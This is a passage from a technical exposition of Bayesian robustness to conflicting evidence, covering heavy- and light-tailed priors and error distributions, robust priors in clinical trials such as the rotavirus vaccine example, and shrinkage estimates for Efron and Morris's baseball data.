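e^(−δx^γ) × x^(−α) × (log x)^(−β)

Power laws have γ = 0. A density with tail e^(−√x) has γ = 1/2. It falls faster than any power of x but is still heavy enough for the analyst to reject the reading completely. An exponential tail has γ = 1 and a normal tail has γ = 2, so the result excludes both. To see which of two densities has the thinner tail, the analyst compares γ first, then δ, then α and β, and stops at the first difference.

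Andrade and Omey reached a similar result through the density of the sum V + X. They assume that f is subexponential as a density, meaning that its tail is flat and the density of the sum of two independent errors approaches 2f(u) for large u. They prove that if g becomes negligible relative to f in both tails, the density of V + X approaches f(u). This is the limit of the normalising integral that Dawid's proof requires.

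When the two tails fall at the same rate, so that g(v)/f(v) tends to a positive constant α, the density of the reading approaches (1 + α) × f(u). A share 1/(1 + α) of the posterior probability then stays near the prior, and the remaining α/(1 + α) lies near the reading. Two identical Cauchy distributions have α = 1 and split the probability evenly. If the prior's scale is instead 2 and the error's is 1, then α = 2 and two thirds of the probability goes to the reading, so precision does matter in a conflict when the tails fall at the same rate.

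Their extension of this case to several readings seems to contain a slip. It gives the limit as the full posterior without the outliers, although a fixed share of the probability stays near them.

### Convergence of the posterior mean

The posterior can tend to the prior without its mean tending to the prior mean. Values near the reading contribute roughly the reading times their probability to the posterior mean. If the reading grows as fast as that probability shrinks, this contribution stays the same. For the mean to converge as well, Desgagné and Angers require that v × g(v)/f(v) tend to 0 and that the prior have a finite mean. In terms of credence, the prior's must exceed the error's by more than 1.

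Suppose the error is Cauchy and the prior is a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so their credences are 2 and 3. The probability that V lies near the reading u is about π/u. At a reading of 1,000 this is only 0.3%, and the posterior is almost the same as the prior. But a 0.3% chance of a value near 1,000 adds about 3.1 to the mean. As the reading grows, the mean tends to π rather than to the prior mean of 0.

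The next table compares this prior with three others, all with the same Cauchy error.

| Prior | Credence of prior | Dawid's integrability condition | Posterior for large u | Posterior mean for large u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 2 | Fails | Two equal peaks | u/2 |
| t, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 2.5 | Fails | Tends to the prior | Grows like √u |
| t, 2 degrees of freedom | 3 | Fails | Tends to the prior | Tends to π |
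| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4 | Holds | Tends to the prior | Tends to 0 |

With 1.5 degrees of freedom, the posterior mean of the true value grows without limit as the reading grows, even though the analyst becomes certain that the reading is wrong. The posterior median tends to 0, so an analyst who reports the median will conclude that the reading hardly matters. The mean is the relevant quantity for someone who chooses outcomes by their expected value, as in the later theorems on optimising a proxy.

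The distinction doesn't matter when credences differ by large amounts. In the example of the portfolio manager and ten experts, every source has a credence of 11, so the credences of two groups of different sizes differ by at least 11. The extra 1 that the mean requires therefore never changes the result, and Desgagné and Angers conclude that the manager's expected return is as robust as the whole posterior distribution.

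## Normal and exponential errors: readings that are never fully rejected

Normal errors do not meet the flatness condition in Dawid's theorem, and O'Hagan proved in 1979 that an analyst who assumes them never rejects a reading, whatever the prior. The borderline case is the double-exponential distribution, whose log density falls in a straight line on each side of its peak. Under double-exponential errors, a distant reading moves the estimate by a fixed amount, regardless of its distance.

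### Normal errors

If the error is normal with variance σ², expanding the square in its density separates the part of the posterior that depends on the reading:

posterior density at v ∝ g(v) × e^(−v²/(2σ²)) × e^(uv/σ²)

Only the last factor contains the reading u. It grows exponentially with v, and faster when u is larger, so the posterior moves towards the highest values that the prior allows as u increases. Nearly all the probability ends up just below 1 if V can't exceed 1, and the estimate grows without limit if V has no upper limit.

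The prior still determines how quickly the estimate rises. Suppose the error is standard normal and the prior density is proportional to e^(−v⁴/4), which has much thinner tails than the error. The most probable value of V given a reading u then satisfies v³ + v = u, so it is 2 for a reading of 10 and 10 for a reading of 1,010. The analyst attributes about 99% of the larger reading to error, but the estimate is five times as high as for the smaller reading.

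Differentiating the posterior mean with respect to the reading gives

d/du E[V | U = u] = Var(V | U = u)/σ²

The right-hand side is positive as long as the analyst is at all uncertain about V, so a higher reading always raises the estimate. *Bayesian Estimation of the Normal Location Model* (De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi, 2025) describes how the estimate behaves under smooth priors that are symmetric around 0 and never rise with distance from it. For a positive reading, the estimate lies between 0 and the reading, and it increases without limit as the reading grows.

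### Double-exponential errors

The double-exponential or Laplace distribution has density f(x) = (a/2) × e^(−a|x|), where a is its rate. The average size of an error is 1/a, so a higher rate means a more precise instrument. Suppose the prior is standard normal. For a candidate value v below the reading, the error u − v is positive, and completing the square gives

g(v) × f(u − v) ∝ e^(−v²/2) × e^(−a(u − v)) = e^(−(v − a)²/2) × e^(a²/2 − au)

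The final factor doesn't contain v, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised. Below the reading, the posterior therefore has the shape of a normal density with mean a and variance 1, and the reading determines only where this shape is cut off.

For candidates above the reading, the error is negative and the same steps give

g(v) × f(u − v) ∝ e^(−(v + a)²/2) × e^(a²/2 + au)

This is the part of a normal density centred on −a that lies beyond u. To compare the two parts, let Z be a standard normal variable. The odds that V lies above the reading rather than below it are

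e^(2au) × P(Z > u + a)/P(Z < u − a)

The first factor grows exponentially with u, but P(Z > u + a) shrinks much faster, roughly as e^(−(u + a)²/2). With a = 1, the probability that V lies above the reading is 25% at a reading of 1, 1.3% at 3 and 0.002% at 5. As u grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1.

Using posterior probabilities, the posterior mean is exactly a[P(V < u) − P(V > u)], because the contributions from the cut-off edges of the two normal densities cancel.

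| Reading u | Expected V, a = 1 | Expected V, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 4.27 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The estimate levels off because raising a candidate value by one unit multiplies its likelihood by the same factor, e^a, as long as the candidate stays below the reading. Readings of 10 and 100 therefore provide the same evidence for choosing between any two values below 10.

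Precision has a much larger effect here than it did with Cauchy errors. Making the instrument five times as precise raises the limit from 1 to 5. The limit also depends on the prior's variance, and becomes aτ² if that variance is τ² instead of 1. In either case the posterior variance returns to the prior variance, so the stated uncertainty again doesn't reflect the conflict.

*Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) uses the double-exponential distribution as an example of partial robustness, as opposed to whole robustness, in which outliers are completely rejected.

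In the earlier example of six measurements, a flat prior and double-exponential errors of rate 1 give a posterior mean of 1.52 from the five lower readings alone. Adding the reading of 25.5 raises the mean to 1.83, and it would still be 1.83 if that reading were 1,000. With all six original readings, the Student t model gave 1.57 and the normal model gave 5.5.

*On Robust Analysis of a Normal Location Parameter* (Choy and Smith, 1997) notes that the double-exponential and Student t distributions are both scale mixtures of normals, so de Finetti's argument applies to both. For a double-exponential error of size x, the reading's weight is its expected precision, a/x, so the product of weight and distance stays at a. Under a t distribution, the weight of a large error falls with the square of the distance, so the product approaches zero. For rejection, arbitrarily large variances must be possible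 and very large ones must be common enough.

The limit depends on the prior having a thinner tail than the error. Suppose the prior is also double-exponential, with rate c. If c = 2 and a = 1, the posterior mean tends to 2/3 as the reading u grows. If the two rates are equal, every value between 0 and u has the same posterior density, and the mean is u/2. If c = 1 and a = 2, the posterior mean is about u − 2/3 for large readings, so the prior's influence is now bounded instead of the reading's.

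### The exponential power family

The normal and double-exponential distributions belong to the exponential power family, also called the Subbotin family, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|^b). A smaller b gives a heavier tail. The influence of a far-off reading depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error density falls. This steepness, called the score, is b × x^(b − 1) for a positive error x.

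With a standard normal prior, the most probable value of V is the point where the fall in the log prior balances the rise in the log likelihood:

v = b × (u − v)^(b − 1)

| b | Most probable V, reading 10 | Reading 100 | Reading 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 13.9 | 46.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 667 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 94.4 | 982 |

For b below 1, the score tends to zero and the analyst rejects the reading in the limit. At b = 1, the score is constant, so the reading's influence is bounded. For b between 1 and 2, the analyst attributes a growing share of the reading to error as the reading grows, but the estimate keeps rising. With b = 1.5, for example, the estimate grows roughly as 1.5 times the square root of the reading. O'Hagan and Pericchi therefore seem to be mistaken in describing the influence as bounded in this range as well.

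Most of the literature on this family assumes a normal error and gives the prior the adjustable tail instead. Choy and Smith extended earlier work on double-exponential and t priors to exponential power and symmetric stable priors. *The extended exponential power distribution and Bayesian robustness* (Choy and Walker, 2003) shows that an extension of the exponential power family can provide robustness that statisticians had thought limited to the t and some stable distributions. *A characterization of Bayesian robustness for a normal location parameter* (Kumar and Magnus, 2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the gap between the reading and the posterior mean to vanish. Normal and double-exponential priors do not satisfy this condition.

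De Luca and colleagues prove that if the score of such a prior tends to a finite constant, the gap tends to the same constant. Since the reading is the sum of V and X, we can swap their roles in this result. With a standard normal prior and an error density that meets their conditions, the expected true value then tends to the limit of the error's score. This limit is 0 for b below 1 and equals a for the double-exponential, which agrees with the direct calculation.

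They also compare four priors for V when the reading is normal with variance 1, each giving V an even chance of lying within one unit of 0. They judge the priors by regret, the amount by which an estimator's mean squared error exceeds the lowest achievable. The maximum regret is 0.45 for a Weibull prior, 0.50 for a Pareto, 0.51 for a double-exponential and 0.63 for a Cauchy. By this criterion the double-exponential, which never loses its influence, does better than the Cauchy, which does lose it.

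The best of the four, the Weibull prior, has tail parameter b ≈ 0.89. Its influence vanishes as the reading grows, but very slowly. It lowers the estimate by about 0.49 at a reading of 10 and by about 0.28 at a reading of 1,000. For any reading an analyst is likely to see, it behaves much like the double-exponential.

### When a higher reading is always better news

With the log-concave errors in the last table, a higher reading never lowers the estimate. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a straight line or curves downwards, so its score never falls as the error increases. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) includes the exponential power distributions with b of at least 1 among its examples. The normal and logistic distributions are also log-concave, but the Cauchy and the other t distributions aren't.

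*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines one reading as more favourable than another if, for every prior that leaves some uncertainty about V, it shifts the whole posterior towards higher values. That is, the posterior probability that V exceeds a given level is never lower than under the other reading, and is higher for at least one level.

Milgrom proved that higher readings are always more favourable if and only if they always increase the odds of a higher candidate against a lower one. For candidates v₁ < v₂, a reading u multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio f(u − v₂)/f(u − v₁). Saumard and Wellner state that this ratio never falls as u rises, for any pair of candidates, if and only if f is log-concave. For the ratio to rise strictly, f must be strictly log-concave. The double-exponential is log-concave but not strictly so, and readings of 10 and 100 can therefore be equally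 good news.

With a Cauchy error, the likelihood ratio of candidate 1 to candidate 0 is (1 + u²)/(1 + (u − 1)²), where u is the reading. It peaks at 2.6 when the reading is about 1.6, then falls to 1.5 at a reading of 5 and 1.2 at 10. An analyst who knows that V is either 0 or 1 should therefore be more confident that it is 1 after a reading of 1.6 than after one of 10.

A light tail isn't enough to prevent such reversals. In one of Milgrom's examples, an employer sees a profit equal to an employee's effort, which lies between 0 and 0.9, plus an error that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A profit of 0.9 must come from an effort of 0.9 and an error of 0, while a profit of 1.0 must come from no effort and an error of 1. The employer can sensibly pay less for the higher profit. This error has no tail, but its distribution isn't log-concave because there is a gap between its two possible values.

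Bradley Efron had proved a related theorem in 1965. If V and X are independent and both log-concave, the expected value of any function that never decreases in either of them also never decreases in their sum. A higher reading therefore can't lower the estimate of the true value or the estimate of the error. Saumard and Wellner prove a special case by differentiating the conditional expectation. Writing s for the error's score, the result for V is

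d/du E[V | U = u] = −Cov(V, s(X) | U = u)

For a fixed reading, a larger V means a smaller X. If f is log-concave, a smaller X means a smaller or equal score. The covariance of V and the score is then zero or negative, so the estimate of V can't fall as the reading rises. The corresponding argument for the estimate of X uses the shape of g instead.

Efron also proved a result that does not require V and X to be independent (Saumard and Wellner, 2017). For any pair V and X, the monotonicity property holds exactly when, for every fixed v and x, the probabilities that V exceeds v and that X exceeds x, given the reading, never fall as the reading rises.

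The theorem doesn't extend directly to several unknowns, even when every distribution is normal. Suppose an instrument measures two quantities. The first has a standard normal prior, and the analyst is almost certain that the second is 0. Both errors have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Readings of 0 and 0 give an estimate of 0 for the first quantity, but readings of 1 and 5 give about −0.86. The analyst infers from the 5 that the instrument is reading high, and so subtracts more than 1 from the first reading.

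### Tweedie's formula and a test result too large to believe

When V is normal, the distribution of past readings shows where higher readings become worse news. Let p be the density of U, and let V have mean 0 and variance τ². Tweedie's formula, which Cunningham uses for this purpose, then gives

E[V | U = u] = −τ² × d/du log p(u)

The formula can be derived from p(u), which is the integral of g(u − x) × f(x) over all errors x. Differentiating the normal density g(u − x) with respect to u multiplies it by −(u − x)/τ², and u − x is the true value V. The derivative of p(u) is therefore −p(u) × E[V | U = u]/τ², and dividing by p(u) gives the formula.

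Differentiating once more shows that the estimate falls as the reading rises wherever log p curves upwards (that is, wherever p is log-convex). An analyst who knows τ² doesn't need to know the error distribution, because they can estimate p from the readings.

The normal component acts as normal noise around the other component, here X, and O'Hagan's case shows that an estimate made through normal noise always rises with the reading. This rules out another case Cunningham lists, in which log p curves downwards so sharply that a higher reading lowers the estimate of X.

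Cunningham gives the example of a website test with an implausibly large result. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose the true effects of website changes are normal with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In 99% of tests, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The other 1% are misconfigured, and their errors have a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Measured improvement | Probability that the test was misconfigured | Expected true improvement |
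|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| 7% | 18% | 5.4% |
| 8% | 55% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.15% |
| 12% | Over 99.9% | 0.05% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.22% |

The estimate peaks at about 5.6% for a measured improvement of 6.6%, then falls until the measurement reaches nearly 12%. Over this range, log p curves upwards as results from working tests become rare and most results come from misconfigured ones instead. Past 12%, the estimate rises again, by less than 0.005 points for each extra point measured. The errors of misconfigured tests are still normal, so the analyst never completely rejects a result, even one of 50%.

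A company would need many past tests to estimate the slope of log p at these values, because so few results fall there. Cunningham also notes that people generally think treatment effects are heavy-tailed, which makes the assumption that V is normal doubtful.

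## A clinical trial whose prior information may not apply

Researchers testing a treatment often have results from an earlier trial, perhaps in another country or in adults instead of children. They can use those results as the prior for the new trial, but can't be sure the results apply to the new patients. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009), in *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, argue that such a prior should have heavy tails, so that its influence fades if the new data conflict with it. In a large trial, the sampling error of the estimated effect is close to normal. An analyst who assumes a normal error never fully rejects the new estimate, so the prior is the only source of information they can discard.

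### A rotavirus vaccine in Finland and Venezuela

The main example is a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In a Finnish trial, 8 of 1,128 vaccinated children had severe gastroenteritis, compared with 92 of 1,145 who received a placebo. In a later analysis of a Venezuelan trial, the counts were 70 of 1,112 vaccinated infants and 135 of 1,095 on placebo.

The odds ratio is the odds of illness with the vaccine divided by the odds without it, so a value of 1 means no effect. It was about 0.09 in Finland and 0.48 in Venezuela. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm, whose error is closer to normal. V is the true log odds ratio in Venezuela, and the reading U is the Venezuelan trial's estimate of it, −0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The prior comes from the Finnish result and is centred on −2.45, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If the true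 effect were the same in both countries, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 pairs of trials.

| Prior | Estimated odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (Venezuelan data only) | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Normal | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Cauchy, same centre and scale | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| Berger's prior | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.63 |

All four analyses indicate that the vaccine works, since every interval lies well below 1, but their estimates of its effect differ. The estimated reduction in the odds of illness is 63% with the normal prior and 53% with either heavy-tailed prior. The latter is almost the same as in the Venezuelan data alone. The normal prior also gives the narrowest interval, even though it combines two trials with conflicting results.

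The investigators concluded that children in the two countries responded differently because their exposure to the virus differed. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, since Fúquene and colleagues label the Finnish cases as severe but not the Venezuelan ones. A vaccine that mainly prevents severe illness would look less effective in a count of all episodes. In either case, the Finnish figure is a poor guide to the Venezuelan one, and heavy-tailed priors reduce its influence even if the analyst doesn't know why the two differ.

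### Why they call the usual prior dogmatic

The normal prior is the conventional choice because it is conjugate to a normal error, which means that the posterior is also normal and easy to calculate. If the prior carries as much information as n₀ observations and the trial has n, the posterior mean is

(n₀ × prior mean + n × reading)/(n₀ + n)

In the vaccine example, n₀ is 31 and n is 178, so the prior has 15% of the weight. That weight stays the same however much the two trials disagree, so the prior's effect on the estimate grows in proportion to the conflict, without limit. Fúquene and colleagues call light-tailed conjugate priors dogmatic for this reason. The Cauchy prior moves the log odds ratio by 0.03, compared with 0.26 for the normal prior.

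In a smaller example, adapted from a textbook, experience with similar drugs suggests a response rate of about 20%. The analyst expresses this as a beta distribution equivalent to 3 responses in 15 patients, the conjugate choice for a proportion. Then 16 of 20 new patients respond. The conjugate analysis estimates a response rate of 54%, far from both the 20% the analyst expected and the 80% in the trial. A Cauchy prior on the log odds of a response, with the same centre and scale, gives 77%. For the next 40 patients, the conjugate analysis predicts about 22 responses and the Cauchy analysis predicts about 31.

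Dawid's theorem doesn't cover this example, because the number of responses isn't a true value plus an independent error. Fúquene and colleagues prove one that does. Suppose the prior is a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and the area under the likelihood beyond a distance m shrinks faster than m^(−(ν + 1)). Then, as the centre of the prior moves away from the data, the posterior approaches the one a flat prior would give. The proof splits the range of candidate values in two, like the short proof for a normal prior and a Cauchy error, but with the roles of prior and data reversed.

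For response data, the condition requires at least one patient who responded and one who didn't. If all 20 patients responded, the likelihood would approach 1 as the response odds increased, so only the prior could set an upper limit on the odds.

Conjugate priors became popular partly because heavier tails usually mean numerical integration. Berger's prior, which the statistician James Berger proposed in 1985, avoids this. It is a normal distribution with a random variance, as in de Finetti's argument, and its tails resemble those of a Cauchy distribution. Write σ² for the variance of the reading, β for the scale of the prior and D for the reading minus the prior's centre. The posterior mean then simplifies to

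E[V | U = u] = u − 2σ²/D + 2σ²D/[(σ² + β²)(e^(D²/(σ² + β²)) − 1)]

For large D the last term vanishes, and the prior moves the estimate by only 2σ²/D. This prior is odd in that its shape depends on σ², so it changes with the size of the trial it is meant to inform.

### What an analyst knows about tails

Fúquene and colleagues argue that earlier studies provide a lot of information about the location and scale of a prior but very little about its tails, although the tails determine the answer when the prior and the data conflict. They doubt that anyone could honestly say their beliefs follow a normal distribution rather than a t distribution with six degrees of freedom.

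The two curves are hard to tell apart near the centre. The normal distribution puts 68% of its probability within one unit of scale, and the t distribution puts 64%. Beyond five units, the normal probability is about 1 in 1.7 million and the t probability is about 1 in 400. In the vaccine example, replacing the normal prior with this t distribution changes the estimated odds ratio from 0.37 to about 0.45. Most of the difference between the two analyses therefore comes from a choice that no expert could justify from experience.

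Fúquene and colleagues conclude that if people can't specify the tails reliably, technical criteria such as robustness should determine them. A referee objected that a researcher who has built a prior carefully would want the posterior to reflect it, or would at least want to investigate a conflict between the prior and the data. They reply that such a researcher can include their own prior, but should repeat the analysis with others. The referee's point about investigating a conflict seems stronger than this reply allows, because a heavy-tailed prior resolves the conflict automatically, and someone who reads only the final estimate might never learn of it.

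### Asking what would happen in a conflict

O'Hagan and Pericchi suggest a more direct way to choose tails. The analyst imagines that the next observation conflicts with their expectations and decides whether they would believe the data, believe the prior, or wait for more evidence. Each answer corresponds to a choice of tails, and this question may be easier to answer than one about degrees of freedom.

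The table applies the possible answers to the vaccine trials, with the same centres and scales throughout. It also includes the compromise that the conjugate analysis assumes.

| If the sources conflict | Tail of the prior | Tail of the error | Conclusion about the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the data | Heavy (Cauchy) | Light (normal) | 0.47 |
| Believe the prior | Light (normal) | Heavy (Cauchy) | 0.10 |
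| Wait for more evidence | Heavy (Cauchy) | Heavy (Cauchy) | 71% probability near 0.48, 29% near 0.09 |
| Compromise | Light (normal) | Light (normal) | 0.37 |

Believing the prior would make sense if the new trial could have gone badly wrong, for example if staff had mixed up the vaccine and the placebo. Sampling error alone would not justify a Cauchy distribution in a trial of 2,207 infants. Waiting is sensible if neither source is clearly more trustworthy.

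The analyst should answer before seeing the data. Afterwards, they could choose whichever tail gives the result they prefer.

### Mixing an informative prior with a vague one

In current trials, statisticians often use a mixture prior to protect against conflict between the earlier information and the new data. This prior includes a probability that the earlier information applies. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes one version, the robust meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014.

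The MAP part starts from several earlier trials. The analyst assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial, estimates how much, and predicts the effect in a new trial. Because the amount of variation is itself uncertain, this prediction typically has heavy tails already. Schmidli and colleagues add a vague distribution so that the posterior abandons the old information sooner:

g(v) = w × g_old(v) + (1 − w) × g_vague(v)

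Here w is the prior probability that the old information applies. After the trial, Bayes' theorem updates it:

posterior odds that it applies = w/(1 − w) × p_old(u)/p_vague(u)

The last ratio compares how well the two parts predicted the reading. The posterior is then a weighted average of the two separate analyses.

For the vaccine, the informative part is the normal Finnish prior. The vague part is a normal distribution centred on no effect with a standard deviation of 2, which carries about as much information as one observation. The table shows the posterior probability that the Finnish information applies, for the actual Venezuelan result and two hypothetical ones.

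| Log odds ratio in the new trial | w = 50% | w = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −2.45 (same as Finland) | 92% | 99% |
| −1.45 | 20% | 69% |
| −0.73 (actual result) | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The initial weight hardly matters for the actual result, which was about 3,000 times more likely under the vague part of the prior than under the informative part. The evidence of conflict is weaker for the intermediate result, so the initial weight matters a great deal there.

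*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (2023) describes a mixture with a vague part as an example of a heavy-tailed prior. However, a mixture of two normal distributions still has a normal tail, so the vague part always keeps some influence. With a standard deviation of 2, the vague part has only about half a percent of the weight in the final estimate, so the difference has little practical effect here.

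### Setting the weight

The natural way to choose w is to ask clinicians how relevant the earlier trials are. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) similarly interprets w as the probability that the informative model relates the external data to the new data. An expert who is unsure of w can use its average. The prior density is linear in w, so averaging over possible weights gives the same prior as using the average weight, at least when the model contains only one such mixture.

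*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a method that sets the weight from the trial result instead. The method gives the vague part the smallest weight at which the result no longer counts as a conflict with the mixture. If the result doesn't conflict with the informative part alone, the vague part gets no weight. This avoids diluting good information, but the weight is no longer a probability that anyone held before the trial, and the analysis uses the same data twice.

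The weight also means little unless we know the width of the vague part. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) shows that the posterior odds depend on the weight and on both the location and variance of the vague part. A very wide distribution gives little probability to any particular result. If the vague part had a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 2, an analyst who started with w = 90% would still give the Finnish information more than half the weight after the actual Venezuelan result. Widening the vague part therefore makes the old information harder to discard, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

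### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted trials that borrow earlier data. In 2022, it approved Rebyota, a product for preventing repeat *C. difficile* infections, after a phase 3 analysis that formally incorporated phase 2 results. In nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks companies to simulate conflicts between the prior and the data when designing a trial, including the case in which the treatment has no effect in the new population.

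The draft distinguishes static discounting, which borrows the same amount whatever the trial finds, from dynamic discounting, which borrows less as the conflict grows. Halving the weight of the Finnish data is a static discount. It changes the estimated odds ratio from 0.37 to 0.42, but it would discard half the Finnish information even if the trials agreed. FDA notes that dynamic methods often perform better under conflict but require more choices. It presents mixture priors as a simple dynamic method and interprets each weight as the probability that a data source is applicable. It does not recommend a weight and says that choosing one is the main difficulty.

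Children's trials show why prior information needs some discounting. If a company gave adult results full weight, those results alone would often meet the criteria for success, and the children's data could hardly change the conclusion.

In 2025, ICH, the international council that develops common standards for drug regulation, issued a draft guideline on adaptive trials that is more explicit about rejection. Under the draft, companies should state the maximum amount they will borrow, how borrowing depends on the observed conflict, and when they would borrow nothing. They should also analyse the new trial on its own, which would reveal a conflict that a robust prior had hidden. According to a footnote, ICH members have not fully harmonised this section.

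The European Medicines Agency has not yet taken a detailed position. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists prior-data conflict and robust priors among the topics for the reflection paper. A draft of that paper is due in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028.

### The cost of discarding good information

A prior that is easy to discard helps less when it is right. Suppose a new trial has 100 patients, and the prior carries as much information as another 100 patients. If the true effect follows the normal distribution the analyst has in mind, a normal prior halves the mean squared error of the estimate. Berger's prior achieves 81% of that reduction, so the old information is worth about 68 patients instead of 100.

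In return, the analyst gets protection against a misleading prior. In the same trial, the normal prior makes the estimate worse once the true effect lies more than about 1.7 standard errors from the prior's centre, and the harm grows without limit as that distance grows. Berger's prior can also make the estimate worse, but the harm is limited and disappears at large distances.

A heavy-tailed prior doesn't necessarily increase the posterior variance when the prior and the data agree exactly. Fúquene and colleagues find that a Cauchy prior then gives a smaller variance than a normal prior of the same scale, because the Cauchy density falls more sharply near the centre. They prefer Berger's prior partly because it is more conservative in this situation.

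With a mixture, chance alone can lead an analyst to discount information that applies. If the Finnish information did apply to Venezuela, about one trial in 40 would still produce a log odds ratio of −1.69 or higher. An analyst who began with w = 50% would then give the Finnish part only about half the weight or less.

In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele discusses recent papers showing that borrowing historical control data cannot increase a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, under standard control of false positives. That standard limits the false positive rate even when the historical data are misleading, so the trial needs a stricter threshold for success, which cancels the gain in power. Viele replies that the answer depends on which error rate is controlled, and that borrowing can be the better choice for reducing the number of false positive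 conclusions. Whether it is depends on how often historical data turn out to be relevant, which an analyst also has to judge when choosing w.

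## Roberto Clemente's batting average: judging the best of many scores

In 1975 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris analysed a small baseball dataset that became a standard example of combining evidence. It contains the batting averages (hits divided by attempts, or at bats) of 18 professional players over their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season. The task is to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The prior comes from the other players, whereas in the vaccine example it came from an earlier trial. V is a player's true ability, U is the early average and X is luck.

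### Why it helps to pull every player towards the mean

The early averages ran from 0.156 to 0.400, with a mean of 0.265. If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have given these averages a standard deviation of about 0.066. The actual standard deviation was 0.070, so most of the differences between players were probably due to luck. Over the rest of the season, when most players had at least 200 more at bats, it fell to 0.037.

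Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that each had an approximately normal error with variance 1. If abilities on this scale follow a normal distribution with mean M and variance τ², the posterior mean is

E[V | U = u] = u + (M − u)/(1 + τ²)

Every estimate moves the same fraction of the way from the reading to the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. The analyst doesn't know τ², but the spread of the readings provides an estimate. The James–Stein estimator, in the form that suits these data, takes M to be the average of the k readings and sets the fraction to

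(k − 3) ÷ Σ(uᵢ − M)²

If all 18 players were equally good, the sum would be about 17. The actual sum was about 19, so the fraction is 15/19, or 79%. Each player's estimate therefore keeps 21% of his distance from the mean.

Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that, for three or more normal readings of known variance, the James–Stein estimates, which shrink the readings towards a fixed point, have a lower expected total squared error than the raw readings, whatever the true values are. If the analyst estimates the centre from the data, as here, there must be at least four readings. For the baseball data, *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.0042 for the raw averages and 0.0012 for the James–Stein estimates. Predicting 0.265 for every player gives an error of 0.0013, almost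 as low as the James–Stein estimates.

The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but not a better estimate for each player. Roberto Clemente, who had the highest early average, 0.400, hit 0.346 over the rest of the season. The James–Stein prediction for him was 0.290, slightly further from the truth than his raw average. Efron later named this the Clemente problem. A larger prior variance doesn't solve it, because it shrinks every player's average less, including those of players who had been lucky. Jay Johnstone, for example, started at 0.333 and hit 0.222 afterwards.

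### Priors that limit the pull

Pericchi and Perez attribute the problem to combining a normal prior with squared error. They keep the normal error distribution and try priors with heavier tails. As the earlier results imply, a double-exponential prior caps the pull towards the mean, while the pull of a Cauchy prior approaches zero at large distances. Efron and Morris proposed an estimator with a capped pull in 1972 as an ad hoc fix, and Bayes' theorem with a double-exponential prior gives nearly the same behaviour.

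The table shows the predictions for Clemente and the mean squared error for all 18 players. The "fitted" priors have a centre and spread estimated directly from the data, with their quartiles matched. In the "full" models, the centre and spread have their own priors.

| Method | Prediction for Clemente (actual 0.346) | Mean squared error × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.400 | 4.184 |
| Group mean | 0.265 | 1.348 |
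| James–Stein (fitted normal) | 0.290 | 1.196 |
| Fitted double-exponential | 0.304 | 1.187 |
| Fitted Cauchy | 0.314 | 1.137 |
| Full normal | 0.282 | 1.198 |
| Full double-exponential | 0.298 | 1.168 |
| Full Cauchy, prior on the scale | 0.291 | 1.108 |
| Full Cauchy, prior on the squared scale | 0.309 | 1.117 |

All the heavy-tailed priors have a lower total error than James–Stein, by up to 7%. However, the fitted Cauchy prior's advantage comes entirely from Clemente. For the other 17 players, its mean squared error is about 6% higher than that of James–Stein. By contrast, the model with the lowest total error predicts 0.291 for Clemente, almost the same as James–Stein, and improves mainly by pulling several less exceptional players closer to the mean. A lower total error is therefore weak evidence that a method handles exceptional players well.

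The differences are small partly because Clemente's early average was only about two standard errors above the mean. The fitted double-exponential prior can pull an estimate by at most two standard errors, so this limit hardly affects his estimate. If another player had made 30 hits in 45 at bats, an average of 0.667, the same fitted priors would give estimates of 0.34 for the normal, 0.52 for the double-exponential and 0.64 for the Cauchy.

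An analyst can also arrive at the Cauchy estimates while believing the normal prior. Suppose that mistakes about exceptional players matter more, so the analyst multiplies each squared error by a weight w(v) that grows as ability v moves away from the group mean. The best estimate is then

E[w(V) × V | U = u] ÷ E[w(V) | U = u]

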